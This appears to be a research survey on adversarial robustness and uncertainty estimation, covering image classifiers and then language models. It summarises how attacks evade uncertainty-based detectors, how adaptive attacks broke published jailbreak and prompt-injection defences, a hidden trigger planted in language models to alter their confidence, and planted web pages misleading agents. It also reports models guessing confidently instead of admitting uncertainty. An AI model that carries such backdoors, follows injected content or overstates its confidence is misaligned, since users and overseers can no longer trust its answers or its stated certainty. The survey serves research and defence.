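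The dropout detector did best, flagging 75% of attacked MNIST digits and 95% of attacked CIFAR-10 images when the attacker did not know about it. The first attack designed to evade it also failed, as the detector still flagged 60% of the resulting images. The uncertainty depends on softmax outputs, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so the attack's search could not balance uncertainty against the size of the change to the image.

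Carlini and Wagner then drew a set of fixed dropout patterns, each of which gives an ordinary network, and searched for one change to the input that fools all of these networks. If they all give the same wrong label, the variance is low. This attack evaded the detector 98% of the time. The average L2 size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where it was becoming visible, and fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". It forces an attacker to make a larger change, which could matter if the size of the change is strictly limited.

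Researchers still report favourable results against attacks that are not designed to evade the detector. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty rose sharply under the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Both attacks are usually designed only to change the predicted label, so this result does not show whether uncertainty would still rise if the attacker also tried to keep it low.

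### Confidence can rise under attack

More recent evidence against the second premise comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that on most of 16 datasets, CLIP's predictions had lower entropy on attacked images than on clean ones, meaning that the model was more certain even though it was less accurate.

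*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) used the largest softmax output to tell clean images from attacked ones. With an attack budget of 2/255, the AUROC was 0.37, which is below 0.5 and means that attacked images usually received higher confidence than clean ones.

A consistency score worked better. It measures whether the label stays the same and how much the confidence shifts when each image is altered in six mild ways, such as slight rotation, blur and JPEG compression. The score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. An attacker who penalises instability can evade it, but then changes the label much less often.

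The consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at finding ordinary errors on clean data, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. If a mild change moves the network's list of class scores by Δ, the label can flip only if

top score − second score ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

With a gap of 3, for example, the list has to move by at least 2.12. The unaltered output already contains the gap, so the mild changes can add information only through the size of the movement. Among clean images with similar gaps, that size barely predicted errors (AUROC 0.515).

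### Are Bayesian networks inherently robust?

Dropout is a crude approximation to Bayesian inference, so a more faithful method might do better. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved a result that seemed to support this. Under certain conditions, for almost every point x on the data manifold,

E_θ[ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) ] = 0

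where the average is over the posterior. An attack that follows the average gradient then has no direction to move in.

In the proof, unlimited data and a large enough network ensure that every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly. The loss therefore cannot change along the data manifold, and any slope must point away from it. For each network with such a slope, another agrees with it on all the data but has the opposite slope. A flat prior gives both networks the same weight, so their slopes cancel.

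These conditions, which include unlimited data and the exact posterior, are demanding, but Carbone and colleagues expected much of the protection to survive in practice. Even if the gradient is exactly zero at the original image, a small change to the image can still be harmful. Suppose changing one pixel by δ changes the loss of one network by 3δ + 100δ² and the loss of another by −3δ + 100δ². The average slope at the original image is zero, yet a change of 0.1 raises the average loss by 1. Projected gradient descent can find such a change by starting from a random point near the image.

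Their experiments on MNIST reported accuracy above 90% under attack, and *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extended the claim to attacks that use no gradients. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues accepted the theorem but found errors in the code behind the experiments. The attack averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of using the gradient of the loss on their average prediction. Some class scores were also so large that the computed gradients became zero.

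The code also applied softmax twice. With ten classes, a second softmax keeps the cross-entropy between 1.46 and 2.46 however wrong the network is, so the loss gives the attack little information. This table shows accuracy under attack before and after the corrections.

| Approximation to the posterior | Attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
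| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Researchers treat Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, as the gold standard for Bayesian networks, so a poor approximation cannot easily explain the failure. Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a dropout network scored 4.2% under attack and an ordinary one 4.7%.

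A detection test used an equal mix of clean and attacked images, removing the most uncertain images first and averaging the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, three Bayesian methods scored between 19.7% and 22.9% under many-step attacks, so they mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones, even when the attack targeted only the label.

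On MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2% even when the attack used 40 more steps to lower the uncertainty. This is better than chance and is the best evidence that more exact inference helps. But its score fell to 41.3% on pictures of clothing, and the method is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights.

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) reported that epistemic uncertainty could help detect attacks, but also found regions where dropout's uncertainty failed to rise as full Bayesian uncertainty would. Feng and colleagues also re-examined this work. After corrections to the code, detection was no better than random, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

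### Turning a detector into a classifier

Detection looks easier than classification because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within a distance ε. It can then serve as a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2:

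1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 of the input for an image that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search must succeed, because the detector accepts the original image, which is within ε/2 of the input. Any other accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is correct. A similar construction turns a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 into a detector that works up to ε, although the detector may reject more clean images.

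The theorem gives a way to check published claims about detectors. A CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known result at 4/255 without extra data was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. None of the papers mentioned this implication, and later attacks broke many of the detectors. A method that flags inputs above an uncertainty threshold is also a detector, so the same check applies to claims about uncertainty methods.

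The second step, however, is an intractable search when the detector is a deep network. The theorem therefore does not rule out a practical detector, even if no practical classifier is equally robust. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to achieve robustness with unlimited computation, and that the obstacle seems to be a shortage of data, whereas the construction needs no extra data. This is a reasonable judgement about the state of research in 2021, but it is not part of the proof.

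### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate while leaving the predicted label unchanged. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv altered images so that a network became less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones. The attack worked on ImageNet networks that used softmax confidence, deep ensembles or dropout.

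Suppose a classifier labels 100 signs. It labels 95 correctly, each with 99% confidence, and five wrongly, each with 60% confidence. A rule that accepts answers with at least 90% confidence accepts only the 95 correct answers. If an attacker lowers the confidence of the correct answers to 70% and raises that of the wrong answers to 99%, the rule accepts only the five wrong answers. The accuracy on all 100 signs is still 95%, so a test of robust accuracy would not detect the attack.

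This attacker needs the correct labels to know which answers are wrong, but raising or lowering uncertainty alone requires less knowledge. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) shows that slight changes to images substantially changed the predictive entropy of a small Bayesian digit classifier, making the entropy unreliable for recognising unfamiliar inputs. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes an entropy-maximising attack among its standard tests. Raising uncertainty can itself be harmful, because a classifier that declines every sign must pass them all to its backup.

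An attacker can hide an unfamiliar input by lowering the model's uncertainty about it. Feng and colleagues altered pictures of clothing to make a digit classifier certain about them. On an equal mix of digits and clothing, average accuracy after rejecting uncertain inputs fell from 83.9% to 20.0% for the dropout network and from 83.9% to 47.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

An attacker with access to the training data can target a model's uncertainty estimates without altering any inputs. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks that delete or duplicate training records to make a Bayesian model's posterior wider or narrower while trying to keep its mean the same.

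### Training for accuracy and uncertainty together

If ordinary uncertainty does not rise under attack, training can try to make it rise. In 2019 David Stutz and others proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which asks the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. For an altered image, the target is a mixture of the correct label and U, the distribution that gives every class the same probability:

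target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · U, where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ

With ten classes and ρ = 10, a change of one tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target confidence of 41%. A change of half the budget lowers the target to about 10%, the same as guessing. During training, the attack searches for the altered image on which the network is most confident in a wrong label.

Researchers hope that a network trained to give low confidence at the edge of the attack budget will also do so beyond it. Stutz and others reported that rejecting low-confidence answers also caught larger attacks and attacks measured by other distances, neither of which were used in training. However, the classifier is designed to reject altered images that a person can read easily, so an attacker who only wants to stop it from answering can do so with a faint change.

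Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, combined adversarial training with an evidential network, which outputs parameters αₖ that encode both the class probabilities and the total evidence. Their attack looks for the altered image that most changes the logarithms of these parameters, and training then penalises the change:

L = L_evidential(clean image) + β · D(log α, log α_attacked)

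D measures the difference between the two lists, and β sets its weight. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, the total evidence changes by at most about 11% and no class probability grows by more than 22%. Limiting these changes therefore stabilises both the label and the confidence.

Sournac and colleagues compared methods by how well they support selective prediction. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all images that a model both answers and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. Below are some of their CIFAR-10 results with basic data augmentation, where the attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

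| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 2.8% | 12.3% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| IKL-AT, with a refined divergence penalty | 85.0% | 56.2% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 2.2% | 10.7% |

TRADES classified more attacked images correctly than standard adversarial training, but its AUGRC was worse, meaning it was worse at giving its errors low confidence. Sournac and colleagues conclude more broadly that gains in robust accuracy do not reliably improve uncertainty estimates. Their example is IKL-AT, which had a worse AUGRC than standard adversarial training when they averaged clean and attacked images. But its AUGRC on attacked images alone was slightly better under all four kinds of augmentation, so the worse average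 came from clean images.

Evidential adversarial training had the best combined results, but not because of its special attack. In a separate comparison, replacing that attack with an ordinary cross-entropy attack improved the combined AUGRC from 6.67% to 6.38% and left accuracy almost unchanged. The method also depends on perturbing the weights during training, without which its AUGRC rose to 8.21%. The main tests used attacks that aim for a wrong label. An attack that also aims for low entropy, like the two-stage one in *Attacking Bayes*, would be a harder test.

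*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* applies a similar idea to CLIP by constraining both the amount of evidence and the relative scores of the classes. After this training, the model more consistently assigned higher uncertainty to attacked images than to clean ones.

### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee under attack because an altered image is no longer exchangeable with the clean calibration images. An engineer can restore the guarantee if they know how much a permitted alteration can change a label's score.

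Suppose the calibration threshold is 0.8 and no change within the budget can raise any label's score by more than 0.15. The engineer then returns every label with a score of up to 0.95. The correct label for a clean image has at least a 90% chance of scoring at most 0.8. If it does, it scores at most 0.95 after the attack, so the set still contains it. The higher threshold also makes the set larger. For the smudged speed-limit sign, it adds 60, which had a softmax output of 10%, to the earlier set {30, 80}.

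The difficulty is proving the limit of 0.15 for a deep network. In 2022 Asaf Gendler and others did this with randomised smoothing. They averaged each score over noisy copies of the image, which limits how fast the score can change, and raised the threshold accordingly. Ge Yan and others later pointed out that the guarantee did not account for estimating the average from a finite number of copies, and proposed a correction. Even with a valid guarantee, an attacker can make the sets too large to be useful.

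Kalita and Singh use conformal prediction to certify that an image's label will survive their six mild changes. For each calibration image, they measure the largest value of √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ under those changes. They then choose a threshold that a new image's value has at most, say, a 10% chance of exceeding, and certify the image if the gap between its two highest scores is above that threshold. The chance that an image is certified and then changes label under the six changes is therefore at most 10%. The method needs no labels and only one pass per new image, and the bound held in all 84 runs. The guarantee does not cover an attacker, who can choose changes outside the six.

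### Calibration after adversarial training

Adversarial training often makes networks less confident. In 2022 Julia Grabinski and others found that adversarially trained networks were much less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on clean images. One likely reason is that they train on many images close to a class boundary, where the training loss heavily penalizes high confidence in a wrong label.

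Lowering a network's confidence helps only until the network becomes underconfident. A network that is 85% accurate but reports an average confidence of 65% has a calibration error of at least 0.20, as does one that is 65% accurate and reports 85%. Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that early adversarial training did not remove overconfidence under attack.

Bad calibration can also make a model look robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* found that text classifiers with extreme confidence seemed to resist attacks because that confidence masked their gradients. When the attacker rescaled the confidence with a temperature, much of the apparent robustness disappeared. Researchers should therefore repeat their attacks after temperature scaling when measured robustness improves and confidence also changes greatly.

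### Two measures of one prediction's reliability

Recent work treats robustness and uncertainty as two properties of a single prediction. *Robustness quantification* (2025) measures how much error the model can contain before the prediction changes. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, usually describes a whole classifier and concerns changes to the input.

One version mixes the learned distribution P with an arbitrary distribution Q, in the proportions (1 − ε)P + εQ, and finds the smallest ε that can change the label. Let Δ be the gap between the joint probabilities of the two most likely classes with the given input. The most damaging Q puts all its probability on the runner-up, which catches up when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, so

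ε = Δ / (1 + Δ)

ε is about 1.8% for the common input described earlier, which has joint probabilities of 0.019 and 0.001, and about 0.018% for the rare one. A second version changes the model's individual parameters but keeps its structure.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, combined the two measures by ranking all predictions twice and taking a weighted average of the positions:

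position = γ · (position by uncertainty) + (1 − γ) · (position by robustness)

They chose the weight γ on the training data and scored each ranking by the accuracy that remained after rejecting the least reliable predictions, averaged over all rejection rates. On a breast cancer dataset, uncertainty scored 99.68%, robustness 99.61% and the combination 99.78%. The combination's gain over uncertainty alone is a tenth of a percentage point, which is almost a third of the remaining error. On a survey about healthy ageing, the combination scored 49.1%, below both uncertainty (49.6%) and robustness (51.6%).

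Detavernier and De Bock (2026) found that the parameter-based robustness measure gave the best ranking of naive Bayes predictions on six of 14 datasets, while no uncertainty measure did so on more than three. With only 50 training examples and about a fifth of the training values corrupted, the robustness measure gave the best ranking on nine. This fits the idea behind the measure, since uncertainty is hardest to estimate when data are scarce or have shifted.

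Combining measures helped less consistently. For naive Bayes, combining the mixture-based measure with an uncertainty measure did better than either alone on eight datasets, matched the better one on four and did worse on two. For generative forests, adding the parameter-based measure did better than either alone on only two. These experiments used small tables of discrete data and did not include an attacker. An attacker who can choose the input might find one that scores well on both measures.

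### Robust, calibrated, both or neither

Temperature scaling never changes a model's predicted label, so it can correct calibration on clean data without affecting robust accuracy. A small example shows that a model can be robust, calibrated, both or neither.

Suppose every input is a single number, either −10 or 10. At −10 the correct label is A 95% of the time, and at 10 it is B 95% of the time. An attacker can move the input by up to 1 without changing the correct label. A stable rule answers A for every negative number and B for every positive one. A fragile rule gives the same answers within 0.5 of −10 and 10 but the opposite answers everywhere else. Both rules are right 95% of the time on unaltered inputs, and each can report any level of confidence.

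| Rule | Stated confidence | Accuracy under attack | Robust | Calibrated on unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 95% | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Stable | 99.9% | 95% | Yes | No |
| Fragile | 95% | 0% | No | Yes |
| Fragile | 99.9% | 0% | No | No |

An ordinary ResNet after temperature scaling resembles the fragile rule whose confidence is 95%. Its confidence is about right on clean images, but an attack can reduce its accuracy to almost zero without lowering that confidence.

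## Robustness and uncertainty in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. On a multiple-choice question the model is an ordinary classifier, so the usual definitions of robust accuracy, calibration error and conformal prediction apply. Open-ended answers have no fixed list of labels. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that most uncertainty methods assume such a list, whereas a written answer can have any length and many wordings can share one meaning. Text inputs also differ from images, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 1/255, as a pixel value can.

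### Threat models for text

Pixel distance works fairly well for faint changes to a photograph, but no measure works as well for sentences. Changing "This dose is safe" to "This dose is unsafe" adds two letters and reverses the meaning, while "That amount will do no harm" means nearly the same as the original but shares no words with it. Researchers also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent text, but this relies on a second network that can be wrong. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) adds that sameness of meaning is a matter of degree and that people disagree about it.

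*PSF-Med* (2026) tested how rewording questions affects medical models that interpret images. The share of rewordings that changed a model's answer varied 11-fold between models, and the type of rewording mattered more than the choice between most models.

A threat model for text therefore has to describe the permitted changes instead of setting a single ε.

| System | What the attacker controls | What the attacker wants | Limit |
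|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Spelling, word choice or phrasing | A wrong label | A reader must still get the message |
| Chatbot | The user's whole message | An answer that the developer trained the model to refuse | Often none |
| Agent that reads web pages or email | One document among many | An action that the user did not request | Only that document |

The usual definition of an adversarial example fits only the first row well, because an attacker who writes the whole message has no original input to stay close to. For such attacks, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of forbidden requests that the model fulfils. This rate depends on how many attempts they allow and how they judge the replies.

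### What counts as a wrong answer

An image benchmark checks one label per image, but a biography written by a language model may contain 19 true claims and one false one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count any such reply as an error, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. They also describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a correct answer about mobile phones. The question and reply alone do not show that the user meant landlines.

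Grading is difficult even for short factual questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail removed. A question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and a sensible reply would ask which chief. Two people graded the replies and agreed on 92.5% of the correctness labels they both assigned, but both had marked many requests for clarification as errors. A later check changed 247 labels.

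### Searching over words

Suppose an attacker can replace any three words in a 20-word sentence, choosing from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ possibilities, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 4.5 million years. Images allow even more combinations, but the attacker can use the gradient to decide which way to change every pixel, and each small step gives another valid image.

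A language model's loss also has a gradient with respect to the input embeddings. But a small step from the embedding of "good" lands between words, and rounding it to the nearest word usually gives "good" again. A step long enough to reach another word may leave the region where the gradient reliably predicts how the loss changes.

A model can look robust because the attack used to test it searches poorly. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and others found that existing text attacks often failed against chat models even when brute force showed that a successful input existed. Models that also accepted images were easy to attack by changing the pixels of an image.

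### Adversarial training for language models

The min-max objective needs an attack at every training step, and searching over words that often is expensive. The usual shortcut is to attack the embeddings:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e(x) + δ, y) ]

Here e(x) is the list of embeddings for the text x, and δ can move them to points that match no word. The attacker can follow the gradient again, but ε now limits how far the embeddings move, and real attackers don't have to keep to that limit. In 2016 Takeru Miyato and others used this method on text classifiers but presented it only as regularisation, because an attacker who submits text cannot choose the embeddings freely.

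Later researchers used attacks on embeddings as a defence. In 2024 Sophie Xhonneux and others attacked the embeddings of chat models during training to teach the models to refuse harmful requests under attack while keeping their ordinary answers useful. The models became more resistant to attacks made of real words, although training had not included any. Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to activations deeper in the network.

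A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, just as a classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite certified radius. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how often a hardened model refuses harmless requests.

### Robustness evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Language-model defences, like earlier image defences, have often failed under stronger tests. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and others re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Claudini*, agents have since automated part of this work.

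Robustness certificates for language models are limited to narrow sets of changes. In 2019, Robin Jia and others used bound propagation to certify text classifiers against word swaps from a fixed list of synonyms. Such certificates do not cover free paraphrases.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The simplest measure of uncertainty uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36. A 12-token answer with the same average log-probability per token has a joint probability of 0.017, so researchers usually use that average instead of the joint probability. This treats uncertainty as unrelated to length, which is convenient but has little theoretical support.

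These probabilities can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave a calibration error of 0.007 on part of a standard exam after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. After post-training, which shapes the model into an assistant, the error was 0.074.

Uncertainty is harder to quantify in open-ended text because the probability is spread over different wordings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared the entropy of a model's probabilities over candidate words with the exact entropy on problems where the correct probabilities were known. The correlation was essentially zero before calibration and 0.742 after.

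A user can also ask the model how confident it is as a percentage, or the software can show the model its own answer and read the probability it gives to "True". Most users see neither number and must judge from the wording. Sadi and colleagues found this to be a poor guide. In their tests, run in May 2026, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedges carried some information, but models used them too rarely. Hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56.

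Removing the key detail raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of these cases. They hedged their wrong guesses about as often as their other wrong answers.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared answers by meaning instead of wording:

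1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose five answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "It is Sydney". They form two groups, with shares of 3/5 and 2/5. The version of the method that needs only the text gives

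−(0.6 · log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 · log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

If five answers are all worded differently, counting each wording separately gives an entropy of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it would be zero if all five meant Canberra. The standard version of semantic entropy weights the groups using token probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic word problems. They used 400 test questions from each of the five datasets. They withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few errors when given those passages. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more, at a setting that favours likely tokens, to check whether the model was correct. They used GPT-3.5 to determine which answers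 implied each other.

| Method | Average AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

These models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing methods. The grouping step can also make mistakes. When some answers gave a full date and another gave only the year, the method treated them as different meanings and wrongly reported uncertainty.

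For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, sampled new answers and averaged the entropy. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. If a model has learned a common misconception, all its samples may repeat it, making the entropy zero. Deep ensembles have the same problem when every network shares an error. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle detect some of these errors, because a model may repeat an answer while assigning low probability to its tokens.

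Newer methods combine token probabilities with agreement in meaning. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes several, including CoCoA. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that token and semantic measures fail on different questions, but errors that a model makes consistently and confidently were still hard to identify. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) includes an alternative that takes less, a small classifier trained to estimate semantic entropy from a single pass.

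### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, attribute confident errors to both pretraining and evaluation. Pretraining produces some errors even from perfectly accurate text, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. They expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once. A model could still learn to answer "I don't know", but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give that reply no credit, and the other gives only partial credit.

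Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · L

With L = 0, the expected score is positive for any p above zero, so guessing always beats declining. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must be L = t/(1 − t). For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, while one with a 60% chance has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

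Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets ten of them right.

| Penalty per error | Declines when unsure | Guesses when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to mainstream benchmarks and stating them in each question. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent and declined if they were not. These are the average scores when the question did not mention the scoring:

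| Model | Accuracy, without check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty of 1, without check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check reduced errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The models were also overconfident. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

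The experiment shows that the scoring rule changes which method looks better, but not how much benchmark scoring contributed to the models' behavior. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Other pressures also favor confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer them and that reward models, which score replies during post-training, learn this preference. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that preference.

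Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that adjusts to a stated penalty in a test may misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. Their three categories of correct, incorrect and declined also leave out useful hedged replies such as "probably 1998, but check".

### Abstention in late 2026

Scores have risen rapidly on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalises errors by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. In a later ranking from the firm, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly but scored only 20, so it got about 37% wrong.

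In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In the late-2026 results of its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79% correct and a score of 67, which means it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. When it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about 57% of the time, compared with about 86% for GPT-5.5 in the earlier ranking.

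Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on this measure, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third lowest, 8%, so a low rate does not require much knowledge. The ranking by net score also depends on the penalty. With 9 points off per error, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 108 = −29, although the model might decline to answer more often if the question included that penalty.

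These results measure when a model declines, not whether its stated confidence is calibrated.

### Sensitivity to rewording and uncertainty

If a harmless rewording changes a model's answer, the model should have been uncertain. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a score:

mismatch(x) = S(x) − λ · H(x)

S(x) is the average difference between the model's output probabilities for x and for reworded versions of x, H(x) is the entropy of its output for x, and λ is a weight. A positive mismatch score means that the output changes more than the model's uncertainty would suggest. If S(x) is 0.34, H(x) is 0.10 and λ is 1, the score is 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24.

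Their training method penalises positive scores and large differences between reworded inputs. These are their results for question answering:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.2% | 61.8% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 73.1% | 69.8% | 15.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 74.2% | 61.8% | 7.1% |
| Mismatch training | 74.8% | 73.1% | 5.8% |

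Adversarial training made the model more robust but less well calibrated on all three tasks. Temperature scaling improved only calibration, as it does for image classifiers.

The results deserve caution because Hiremath and Hiremath do not name the models or datasets. The proof of their main theorem, which bounds the worst-case risk, also has a gap because it replaces the largest change under any rewording with the average change, which can be much smaller. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every rewording with full confidence has a mismatch of zero. The experiments cover tasks with a distribution over answers, and the work has not yet been extended to open-ended text.

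There is better evidence for the narrower claim that uncertainty can predict sensitivity to ordinary rewording. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied a medical model that answers questions about images. The model was 78.7% accurate, but rewording the questions flipped 74% of its predictions. Fine-tuning cut the flips to 13%, and predictive entropy, a measure of uncertainty, predicted the remaining flips with an AUROC of 0.823. When the model declined to answer the fifth of questions it was most uncertain about, errors fell from 8.6% to 3.3% of its answers, and flips fell from 12.1% to 5.7%.

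Rewording questions can also change the coverage of conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions with a 90% coverage target. With the standard softmax score, coverage on one dataset was 90.4% for ordinary questions and 99.0% for fully reworded ones. Excess coverage usually means the prediction sets include unnecessary answers. A score that took paraphrases into account gave 90.1% and 90.6%, with smaller sets.

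### Manipulating the confidence itself

In 2025, Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu tested deliberate attacks on models' stated confidence, whereas none of the earlier rewordings was intended to control the model's uncertainty. They found that altered prompts could substantially distort the confidence percentages that models reported, and often changed the answers too. Common defences helped little or made the problem worse.

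An attacker who can tamper with training has more control. In 2024, Qingcheng Zeng and others planted a hidden trigger in language models that changed their uncertainty on multiple-choice questions without changing the chosen answer. An accuracy test would miss this, as it would miss the similar attacks on image classifiers.

Agreement between samples does not protect against an attacker who controls what the model reads. If a planted web page gives a false date and all five sampled answers repeat it, the semantic entropy is zero.
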